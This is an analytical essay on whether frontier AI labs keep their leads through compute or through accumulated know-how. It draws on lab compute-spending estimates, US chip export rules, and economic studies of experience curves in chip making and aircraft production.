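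| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Compute for serving users | Both, over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | $6.8bn |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $0.14bn | $0.04bn | $0.24bn |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $0.18bn | $0.01bn | $0.38bn |

By this estimate, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. For research and development alone, it spent seven or eight times as much as the two combined. But the Chinese labs have separate budgets, and Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on research compute as Z.ai and about 22 times as much as MiniMax. The Chinese companies disclosed their figures when they listed their shares, while Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's from press reports of the company's own projections.

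Followers also have to increase their computing power quickly to keep the ratio from growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, more than the company paid in all of 2025.

### Why cleverness may not close the gap

A lab with few chips can try to get more out of each one by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch's main point is that any of these closes the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders. If a leader has ten units of compute and a follower has one, a technique that doubles the efficiency of both leaves them with the equivalent of twenty and two.

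Poorer labs may be more inventive, because scarcity pushes them towards efficiency and a rich lab loses more money when a gamble on a huge training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. But rich labs can afford more experiments, and some techniques, including the transformer, save more compute the larger the training run. Rich labs also pay researchers more. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

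Epoch adds that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute, which weakens this evidence. The salaries show an advantage in money, which pays for staff as well as chips.

Rich labs can copy their rivals too, and they have the staff and spare chips to do it quickly. Epoch had heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing the first one. Copying is easier still when rivals publish their models. A poorer lab needs compute even when it knows exactly what to do. If its training run takes three months, the leader makes three more months of progress in the meantime.

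Epoch rates training on the leaders' outputs as the most promising route for followers, though it guesses that the saving falls short of tenfold.

This argument is compatible with much of the case that know-how leaks. If techniques spread among all labs within months, the labs end up with similar know-how, and compute determines which of them leads.

### Where the compute goes

Most of a lab's research compute doesn't go into the models it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of this compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, failed or unreleased models and basic research.

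If followers can skip experiments because a rival's release has shown which ideas work, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for a video model called Hailuo 02. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable given that it covers only three companies.

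Even so, both followers spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on work other than the final runs. They still had to experiment, whatever had leaked to them from the frontier. This counts against the strongest version of the leak argument, and it brings the compute view close to the view that training is a craft.

### Buying experience with chips

Labs learn by running experiments. A lab with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many, so it gains experience faster and can also train larger models. Tay gambled at Reka because his team lacked the compute to run the experiments.

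This makes the effects of compute and know-how hard to separate in data. Suppose a lab's effective compute is C × K^b, where C is its current compute, K is all the compute it has ever used for experiments, and b measures how much experience improves its efficiency. If two labs spend the same share of their budgets on experiments and grow at the same rate, a leader with ten times the C also has ten times the K, so its effective compute is 10^(1+b) times as large. If b is 0.2, to take an illustrative value, the advantage is about sixteenfold. A factor of 10 comes from current compute, and a factor of 1.6 comes from the experience gained through past experiments. An analyst comparing budgets with results would see only that bigger spenders do better, and might credit the whole advantage to compute.

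Experience bought this way may not protect a leader for long. When spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's roughly has, the latest year accounts for three-quarters of the lab's total spending to date. A newcomer that matched the leader's budget for that year, and spent it equally well, would have bought three-quarters as much experimentation as the leader had in its whole history. Those who see training as a craft would object that a newcomer can't spend the money equally well because it doesn't know which experiments are worth running. Evidence from labs whose results don't match their compute could settle this.

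### Labs that don't fit

The labs with the most compute have not always led. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million, while Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". Yet Anthropic led at the time in coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes that lead as especially strong until OpenAI roughly caught up in 2026, and adds that Google, unlike OpenAI, did not stay close. Epoch also thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Meta, another of the five labs with the most compute, still went on an expensive hiring spree.

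Defenders of the compute view can answer that these gaps are small. The estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't tell which had more compute, and Epoch doesn't know how Google and Meta divide chips between their labs and their other businesses. Epoch claims only that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Skill could therefore decide the order among labs with similar budgets, while compute separates that group from everyone else.

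Causation may also run the other way, because a lab that builds a better model wins customers, and their money pays for more chips. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's share-offering documents, puts Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion and its spending on compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion. Some of the link between compute and capability may therefore reflect earlier skill, and Epoch's comparison of budgets can't rule this out.

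Followers that do better than their budgets predict are a harder problem for the compute explanation. At the rates of progress in the opening worked example, a tenfold gap in effective compute amounts to a lead of more than ten months, but followers have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which approached the leading American systems despite the company's comparatively limited compute (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*).

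One reply is that followers close the gap partly with resources that don't appear in their budgets. Moonshot, for example, faces allegations that it improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips to develop K3. Another reply is that total budgets exaggerate the gap in training. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. A chip shortage can also have effects that benchmarks don't measure. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of K3's release because it lacked the compute to serve them.

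The first reply is hard to test, because one can always suppose that a strong follower had more chips, or more help from rivals' models, than it admitted. A fairer test would cut a lab's compute by a known amount and leave its staff and methods unchanged.

### The remote-access rule as a test

In November 2026 the US government did something close to this. Its earlier export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, estimated this remote access as equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than half of what OpenAI had a year earlier.

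The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule, effective November 19, to stop companies getting round the existing controls in this way (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's summary, says suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips when they know a data centre will use them to give "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s at one site or across linked sites, while frontier training runs use many thousands.

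Chinese chips are unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. According to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Cottier and Bye estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

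Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with the matter said this could stretch to a year or longer if the company lost all its overseas compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company's next model, Kimi K4, would be significantly larger than K3.

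The rule takes away chips but leaves Moonshot its researchers, code and past experiments. If compute separates labs, Moonshot should fall further behind even though its people are as skilled as before. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If know-how matters more, an experienced team should lose less ground, because it can choose its few experiments well and keep picking up techniques from abroad. The strongest evidence against the compute view would be if Moonshot kept to its six-month schedule, at about the same lag, with far fewer chips.

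A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes this change, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the outputs of stronger ones. Z.ai has already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter, cited in a news agency report in The Business Times, said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Comparing labs that rented many chips abroad with labs that rented few would help, since both groups face the same safeguards.

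Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, so a slower Moonshot might be short of training capacity, experience or both. The timing could help distinguish these causes, because a shortage of training capacity should delay the next model, while the effects of lost experience should build up over several.

Some labs will also find ways to use less compute. A few days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times the size. If the claim holds up, the design has made up for a good deal of missing compute, at least until labs with more compute adopt something similar.

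The rule may have less effect than its text suggests, since the government could grant licences and Moonshot has looked for other suppliers. Before the rule came in, Moonshot was reportedly seeking Nvidia chips through European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Because a large model takes months to train, the first releases to reflect the rule fully will probably come in the middle of 2027 or later.

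## What experience curves and chip factories show

Economists have spent decades measuring how much cheaper aircraft, cars and memory chips become as firms make more of them. They have also studied who benefits and for how long. Most claims about durable leads in AI draw on this work, usually on studies of the chip industry, but the findings are less favourable to leaders than those claims suggest.

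### The formula

T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the first well-known curve in 1936. He plotted the cost of an airframe against the number built and found that cost fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total doubled. The usual way to write this is:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here n is cumulative output, C(1) is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. Engineers call this an 80% curve, because each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the example of aircraft, where the eighth plane takes 80% as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth 80% as much as the fiftieth.

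Suppose one firm has made eight times as many units as another, and neither learns from the other. Eight times is three doublings, so at a 20% learning rate the first firm's unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the second firm's.

A curve of this shape doesn't prove that learning took place. According to Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012), Wright avoided calling it a learning curve, and only one of his three explanations was clearly about learning. Causation can also run from cost to output, because a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that governments have still often treated the relationship as causal and used it to justify supporting particular industries.

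Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economic theory in 1962 with *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years with no new investment. In Arrow's model, one firm's experience also raises productivity at other firms. Firms earn nothing from this benefit to others, so they invest less than would be best for society.

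The consulting firm BCG, which built its experience curve on semiconductor price data, drew a more aggressive lesson. If learning stays inside the firm, the firm with the most output has the lowest costs, can charge the lowest prices and so sells even more. BCG's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* recalls a client whose long record of cutting costs had only kept it alive as a marginal competitor, because it was chasing its "larger competitors down the cost curve". Arrow and BCG used much the same curve but reached opposite conclusions about leads because they made different assumptions about spillover, the part of one firm's learning that benefits others without payment.

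### Counting rivals' output

It is easy to add spillovers to the formula. Suppose that every unit a rival makes teaches a firm a third as much as a unit of its own. A leader has made 800 units and a follower 100:

- The leader's experience is 800 + 100/3, or about 833 units.
- The follower's experience is 100 + 800/3, or about 367 units.

The leader now has about 2.3 times the follower's experience instead of eight times, and its unit cost is about 77% of the follower's instead of 51%, so it has lost more than half of its cost advantage. The follower has also learned more from the leader's output (267 units' worth) than from its own.

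The one-third figure comes from Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), still the most cited study on chips. It uses quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms that made DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, and covers seven generations of chips, from those holding about 4,000 bits to those holding about 16 million.

Firms don't publish what each chip costs to make, so Irwin and Klenow inferred costs from prices and market shares. All the firms sold nearly identical chips at one market price. If a firm found it worthwhile to sell more than its rivals at that price, its costs were presumably lower. In their model, a firm's marginal cost is the price times (1 − s/1.8), where s is its market share and 1.8 is an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. A firm with 18% of the market therefore has a marginal cost of 90% of the price,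 and a firm with 9% has a marginal cost of 95%. (This cost already credits the firm for the savings that today's output will bring later.)

Irwin and Klenow estimated how much a firm's own output, other output in its country and output abroad each added to its experience. Costs fell by about 20% on average for each doubling of experience, less than the 28% that the industry commonly quoted. A unit made by another firm in the same country added 0.28 times as much experience as a unit the firm made itself, and a unit made abroad added 0.32 times as much. They found no evidence for two beliefs that many people held at the time, that Japanese firms learned faster and that they learned from American firms without American firms learning from them in return.

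These estimates are less certain than their fame suggests. The approach with the fewest assumptions gave spillover estimates too imprecise to use. The precise estimates came from a simpler model that, by Irwin and Klenow's own account, probably overstates spillovers and understates learning. When they allowed costs to fall with calendar time as well as with experience, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for one generation dropped to 1.3% and the rate for the next jumped to 31.5%. Experience and time increase together, so their effects on costs are hard to separate. The study also couldn't show whether know-how spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or engineers talking to each other.

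### A new chip resets much of the curve

The most important result for the length of a lead is that experience with one generation of chips usually did little to lower costs in the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it mattered in only two of seven cases. When firms moved from the 256K chip to the 1M chip, each unit of old experience counted for about an eighth of a new unit, and in most other cases the effect was close to zero.

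Consistent with this, seven firms with no experience of the 16K generation successfully entered the market for the 64K chip, while five existing makers dropped out. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that a government's gains from subsidising its chip makers would probably be short-lived.

Other studies reached different results. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied EPROMs, a kind of memory chip that keeps its data without power. It also found that firms learned mostly from their own output, but that learning carried over widely between generations. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a study of DRAM firms, accounted for the fact that most firms make several kinds of chip at once. It found smaller learning effects overall, and larger ones early in a chip's life.

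All of this concerns memory chips made decades ago. According to the 2025 slide presentation *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, nobody had produced rigorous evidence on these questions since Irwin and Klenow, although the industry had changed a great deal. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) helped fill the gap. Using data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, it estimated a learning rate of around 22%. A foundry learned mostly about the process it was running, but some of the learning carried over to its other processes, which gives an established foundry a head start that the memory makers mostly lacked.

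They also found large spillovers between countries, which they attribute to chip designers and foundry suppliers that work with foundries in several countries and carry know-how between them. These spillovers depend on firms choosing to work together, so a country learns much less from everyone else's output if a firm or government cuts it off.

### Why yields take practice

Most of the learning in a chip factory, or fab, shows up as a higher yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow report that as much as 90% of the output may be faulty early in a chip's life, and that this share can fall below 10% with experience. Processing a silicon wafer costs about the same whether or not its chips work, so raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each good chip to a ninth.

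Yields start low because a modern chip goes through hundreds of steps, and nearly all of them have to go right. If a process has 500 steps and each one leaves 99.9% of chips undamaged, about 61% of the chips will work. If each step leaves 99.99% undamaged, about 95% will. A fab therefore has to find and fix faults that affect one chip in a thousand at a single step.

Many of these faults come from small physical differences that no manual lists. Two machines of the same model can lay down films of slightly different thickness, a chamber can drift as residue builds up on its walls, and a pattern can land a few nanometres out of line with the layer below. A wafer takes weeks or months to pass through the fab, and engineers may not discover a fault until they test it at the end. They then compare the faulty wafers with good ones to see which machines the faulty ones had in common. They can make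 more comparisons as they process more wafers, and a newcomer with identical machines has no past wafers to compare.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked on them, not simply because the fabs made more wafers. Two fabs with the same output can therefore learn at quite different speeds.

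Yields also can't go above 100%, which limits how long a firm can keep a large cost advantage through better yields. A fab with a 30% yield pays three times as much for each good chip as one with a 90% yield. Once the slower fab reaches 85% and the faster one 95%, the slower fab pays only about 12% more.

### Copying a whole factory

The evidence is mixed on how well chip companies can move know-how between their own plants. IBM's engineers wrote in 1982 that plants in Germany and Vermont compared their yields on the same memory chip in minute detail, and that a breakthrough at one soon reached the others. Irwin and Klenow contrast this account with a 1988 study of Japanese firms, which held that much of the learning did not transfer because yields depended on conditions at each plant. Hatch and Mowery likewise found that some know-how is lost when a process leaves the factory that developed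 it.

Intel uses a method called Copy Exactly to reproduce a process developed in one fab at its other fabs. Engineers at the receiving fabs must match everything that could affect the result, including the model and settings of each machine, the suppliers of chemicals and the layout of pipes. They can change the process only after showing that the change helps, and then every fab adopts it.

Copying exactly works even when no one knows which details matter. The British laser builders did it on a small scale when they put their capacitor on a metal frame because their hosts had done so. The method also explains why know-how can be easy to move within a company and hard to move outside it, since Intel's engineers can go into the original fab and measure it, while rivals have no access.

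TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, delayed the start of production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that for many fab jobs the bottleneck is often job-specific skill and keeping staff, more than formal education. Yet in October 2024 Bloomberg reported that the head of TSMC's American business had told a webinar that yields in Arizona were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

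That figure comes from a company executive and covers early production of a process that TSMC had already refined in Taiwan for years. Even so, it suggests that the know-how isn't tied to one place or workforce, since TSMC was able to move it across the Pacific in a few years by sending its own people and procedures. The Arizona plant doesn't show whether another firm could have done the same with the same building and machines.

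### SMIC and the missing machines

China's largest chip maker, SMIC, is the usual example of a follower that hasn't caught up despite the money spent on it. The most advanced fabs print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government hasn't let it sell them to China. SMIC uses an older type of machine and prints the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds steps and another chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield.

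In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a chip that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process (the number labels the generation, and smaller is newer). TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, also without EUV machines, so SMIC was about five years behind on a route it knew could work. In early 2024 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that SMIC's yields on its advanced processes were less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the paper reported that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40%. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that a newer Huawei phone chip used an improved SMIC process that still fell well short of the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020.

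Doubling the yield roughly halves the cost of a good chip. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, halving it would take about nine times as much output. Unless SMIC's cumulative output grew that much in a year, SMIC was learning faster than the memory makers did. That would be expected of a follower that starts with a low yield and knows what is possible.

SMIC's lag therefore doesn't measure how long manufacturing know-how protects a leader, because SMIC lacks equipment as well as experience, much as a Chinese AI lab lacks chips as well as skill. Goldberg and colleagues add that China had less help than its neighbours. Japan's government arranged technology licences for its firms, South Korean companies formed alliances with American ones, and Taiwan's public research centre ran a pilot plant with the American company RCA before it spun off TSMC. Goldberg and colleagues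 found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. On this evidence, outsiders have caught up in chips mainly when somebody with the know-how was willing to teach them.

### When firms forget

The basic formula assumes that a unit made ten years ago contributes as much to learning as one made last month. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) tested this using labour hours that Lockheed provided for almost all of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984.

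For the first 112 planes, the hours per plane followed a textbook curve. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Then the hours started to rise. There was a strike in late 1977, early in the rise, but Benkard doubts that it was the cause, because Lockheed was building very few planes at the time and hours peaked again in March 1980. Lockheed also wasn't simply keeping idle staff on the payroll, because hours per plane would then have peaked when output was lowest, and they peaked when output was high.

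Benkard's explanation was that the company was losing experience. Output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. When Lockheed laid people off it often couldn't rehire them, and a union contract that let senior workers move into other jobs meant that a single vacancy could change who did as many as ten. He replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks a little every month:

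E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + planes built last month

He estimated that the company kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next. That compounds to 61% over twelve months, a loss of 39% a year. With this loss included, the curve fitted both the fall in hours and the rise.

If a firm loses 4% of its experience each month and builds two planes a month, it ends up with 2/0.04, or 50 planes' worth of experience, no matter how many it has built in total. If a leader and a follower build at the same rate, the leader's extra experience also shrinks by 4% a month and halves about every 17 months, even if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

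Experience didn't transfer fully between versions of the same plane either. Lockheed introduced a shorter TriStar in 1978, and experience building the older type counted only about 70% as much towards building the new one. The first short TriStar therefore took about 25% more labour than another plane of the older type would have.

Aircraft may be an extreme case of forgetting, because workers build each plane largely by hand and may repeat a task only once every few weeks. Benkard noted that the other industries with evidence of forgetting, shipbuilding and service franchises, were also labour-intensive and had high staff turnover. In chip making, much of what engineers learn ends up in machine settings and written procedures, so the factory keeps it when technicians leave.

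*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used detailed records from a major carmaker's assembly plant and found that workers didn't retain most of the knowledge gained there, though they were an important channel for learning because they noticed the problems. When a second shift started work on the new models, it soon matched the quality that the first shift had taken weeks to reach. The plant had systems for measuring and correcting faults, and the fixes had become part of how the line ran.

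Know-how stored in the plant is what the opening section called a routine. A firm loses less of it when people leave, and a rival gains less by hiring a few of them, than when the know-how is stored in workers, as at Lockheed. A leader that wants a lasting advantage should therefore prefer routines like the car plant's, although a routine that nobody updates can become a burden when the product changes.

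### How long the advantage lasts

Comparing the two firms with 800 and 100 units shows how much each effect matters. The table uses the 20% learning rate throughout and leaves out forgetting.

| Situation | Leader's unit cost as a share of the follower's |
|---|---|
| Neither learns from the other | 51% |
| Each rival unit counts for a third | 77% |
| The same, after each has made another 800 units | 91% |
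| The same as the second row, but both then move to a new product, an eighth of their experience carries over and each makes 100 units | 91% |
| Both start a new product together and nothing carries over | 100% |

In the third row, the follower matches the leader's output from now on. The leader's cost advantage falls from 23% to 9% by the time each has made another 800 units, and forgetting would shrink it faster. Under the definitions used here, most of the original advantage counts as scale, because it disappears when the follower matches the leader's output.

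A cost advantage lasts when the leader keeps producing more than the follower. If the leader makes four units for every one the follower makes, and a third of experience still spills over between them, the leader's costs stay at about 82% of the follower's for as long as both make the product. Spillovers make this advantage smaller but don't erode it over time, and forgetting doesn't change it, because both firms lose experience at the same rate. This is the defensible version of BCG's argument. However, a follower with enough money can end the advantage by producing more, as long as it can sell the output.

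Leads erode most when a new product arrives. Irwin and Klenow describe generations of memory chips that began with a single firm and ended with up to 20 competitors. A firm could stay ahead for years in that market, and so hold a standing lead, only by being early to one generation after another. Long experience doesn't guarantee that. Intel had led the industry in manufacturing for decades when it planned its 10-nanometre process for 2016, but it didn't ship the chips in volume until 2019. By then TSMC had been making comparable chips for a year.

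The studies suggest that learning by doing gives a lasting advantage only when the product changes slowly, output is steady, most of the learning stays in the plant and the leader keeps outselling everyone else. Advanced foundries come closest to meeting these conditions, because their learning carries over between processes and rivals can't easily buy the machines or hire whole teams. Memory chip makers in the 1980s had high volume but lacked that continuity, and Lockheed lacked both.

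## Whether large-model training follows an experience curve

An experience curve for AI would need measures of unit cost and cumulative output. The money or compute needed to reach a given capability roughly measures unit cost. Cumulative output is harder to define, because a lab finishes few models and no two are the same product.

### What to count as output

The number of models released would be the most literal measure of a lab's cumulative output, but it counts a minor update the same as a new frontier model. Counting training runs gives a larger number, but the runs are just as uneven. According to Interconnects, Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used 100 to 600 GPUs throughout its work on Tülu 3, from mid-July to 21 November 2024. Most experiments used 8 or 32 GPUs, but a few used 256 for several days. Measuring total compute gives larger runs more weight and allows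 comparisons between labs, but it also includes runs that taught the lab nothing.

Tülu 3 also produced something close to a published learning curve. The models' test scores, plotted in the order the team trained the models, rose quickly and then levelled off, roughly along a logarithmic curve. Lambert attributes some of the levelling to the choice of tests. The plot shows how fast one team improved one recipe, but it can't show whether the team's next project would start from a better position.

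*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) treats the scaling laws as Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft", because a model's error falls as a power of the data and compute used to train it. The mathematical form is the same, but in a scaling law the learner is the model, and every new model starts from scratch. A follower with the same data, methods and compute would move down the same curve, however many models the leader had trained before. A lab's own experience would shift the whole curve, giving lower error for the same compute.

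### Why falling prices do not show a curve

In Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. They found that the cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

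The price data fit different learning rates equally well, because the rate depends on how the analyst measures experience. If a lab's cumulative compute quadruples each year, it doubles twice, so a 13-fold annual fall in cost is a 72% fall per doubling. If the analyst instead counts models shipped, and that total doubles once a year, the same fall is 92% per doubling.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) explain in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that when cumulative output grows at a constant rate, an experience curve and a simple time trend predict the same costs. Across 51 products and technologies, the two forecast about equally well because output had mostly grown smoothly. Only uneven growth can distinguish them. AI compute has grown steeply and fairly steadily. OpenAI's spending on it is rising about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest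 work*. Economists would learn more from a sudden loss of compute, such as the November chip rule may cause at some Chinese labs, than from several more years of steady growth.

Research and scale have both grown over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate some of the causes of falling prices, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so hosts can't charge much above cost. After removing the effect of better hardware, they attributed the remaining fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. But their definition of algorithms includes better training data and distillation, and a lab can get much of both from other people's work.

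The price falls don't look like a single curve either. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the group of models that scored highest on the science test, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest group. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive. One reader of their article asked how much of the fall came from companies selling at a loss.

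Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model from any company, which is the bigger problem for estimating how long a lead lasts. Their series could fall 13-fold a year whether each lab kept everything it learned to itself or all of them shared it.

### The nearest thing to a learning rate

No published study appears to have estimated a learning rate for large-model training in Wright's sense. The nearest equivalent is the "return to research", which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use to ask whether AI that speeds up AI research could make progress accelerate. Their starting point is a model by the economist Charles Jones. A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed for a given capability, and R is research effort, which combines staff and research compute. In the simplest case:

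dA/dt = R × A^(1−β)

With a larger β, improvements become harder to find more quickly as efficiency rises. Solving the equation gives A proportional to (cumulative research effort)^(1/β). This is an experience curve with cumulative research in place of cumulative output, and the return to research, 1/β, corresponds to b in Wright's formula. If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives an estimate of 1/β.

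Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both rates. Staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute makes up the rest, research effort roughly triples every year. The table applies that figure to the efficiency growth estimates they list.

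| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Fall in compute needed per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 23% |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 44% |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 50% |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 55% |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 77% |

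The estimated learning rates for AI range from 23% to 77%, compared with about 20% for memory chips. That range is too wide to forecast with, and the method probably overstates the return. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of such methods, finds that dividing growth rates probably gave much too high a return for computer chess, the field with the best data, where a fuller method gave 0.825. For reinforcement learning, the survey's 90% interval runs from about 0.46 to 3.67. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 for software in general.

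Growth in compute also makes these figures harder to interpret. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the existing estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and that some advances, such as the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. Some of the apparent return to research may therefore come from larger compute budgets.

Even a precise estimate of the return to AI research would not show how much of that return comes from practice. The AI estimates attribute all gains to research, including those from whatever engineers learn by running the machines. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes the opposite problem in energy technology, where a curve fitted only to cumulative output attributes gains from research to learning by doing.

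Existing estimates also pool data from the whole field. Irwin and Klenow could separate a chip maker's own learning from its rivals' because they could infer each firm's costs from its market share. No comparable data exist for AI labs. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute labs spend running models to help with research, no series of research budgets over time, and only uncertain estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. Economists would need those figures for each lab to estimate how much of the learning stays with the lab that did it.

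### How quickly a recipe goes out of date

Without a measured curve, the next best test is whether model training has the features that produce curves in factories. One of those features is a product that changes slowly, but post-training has changed quickly. In Interconnects' 2026 conversation *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert concluded that recipes had changed more in the last year than in the three years before it.

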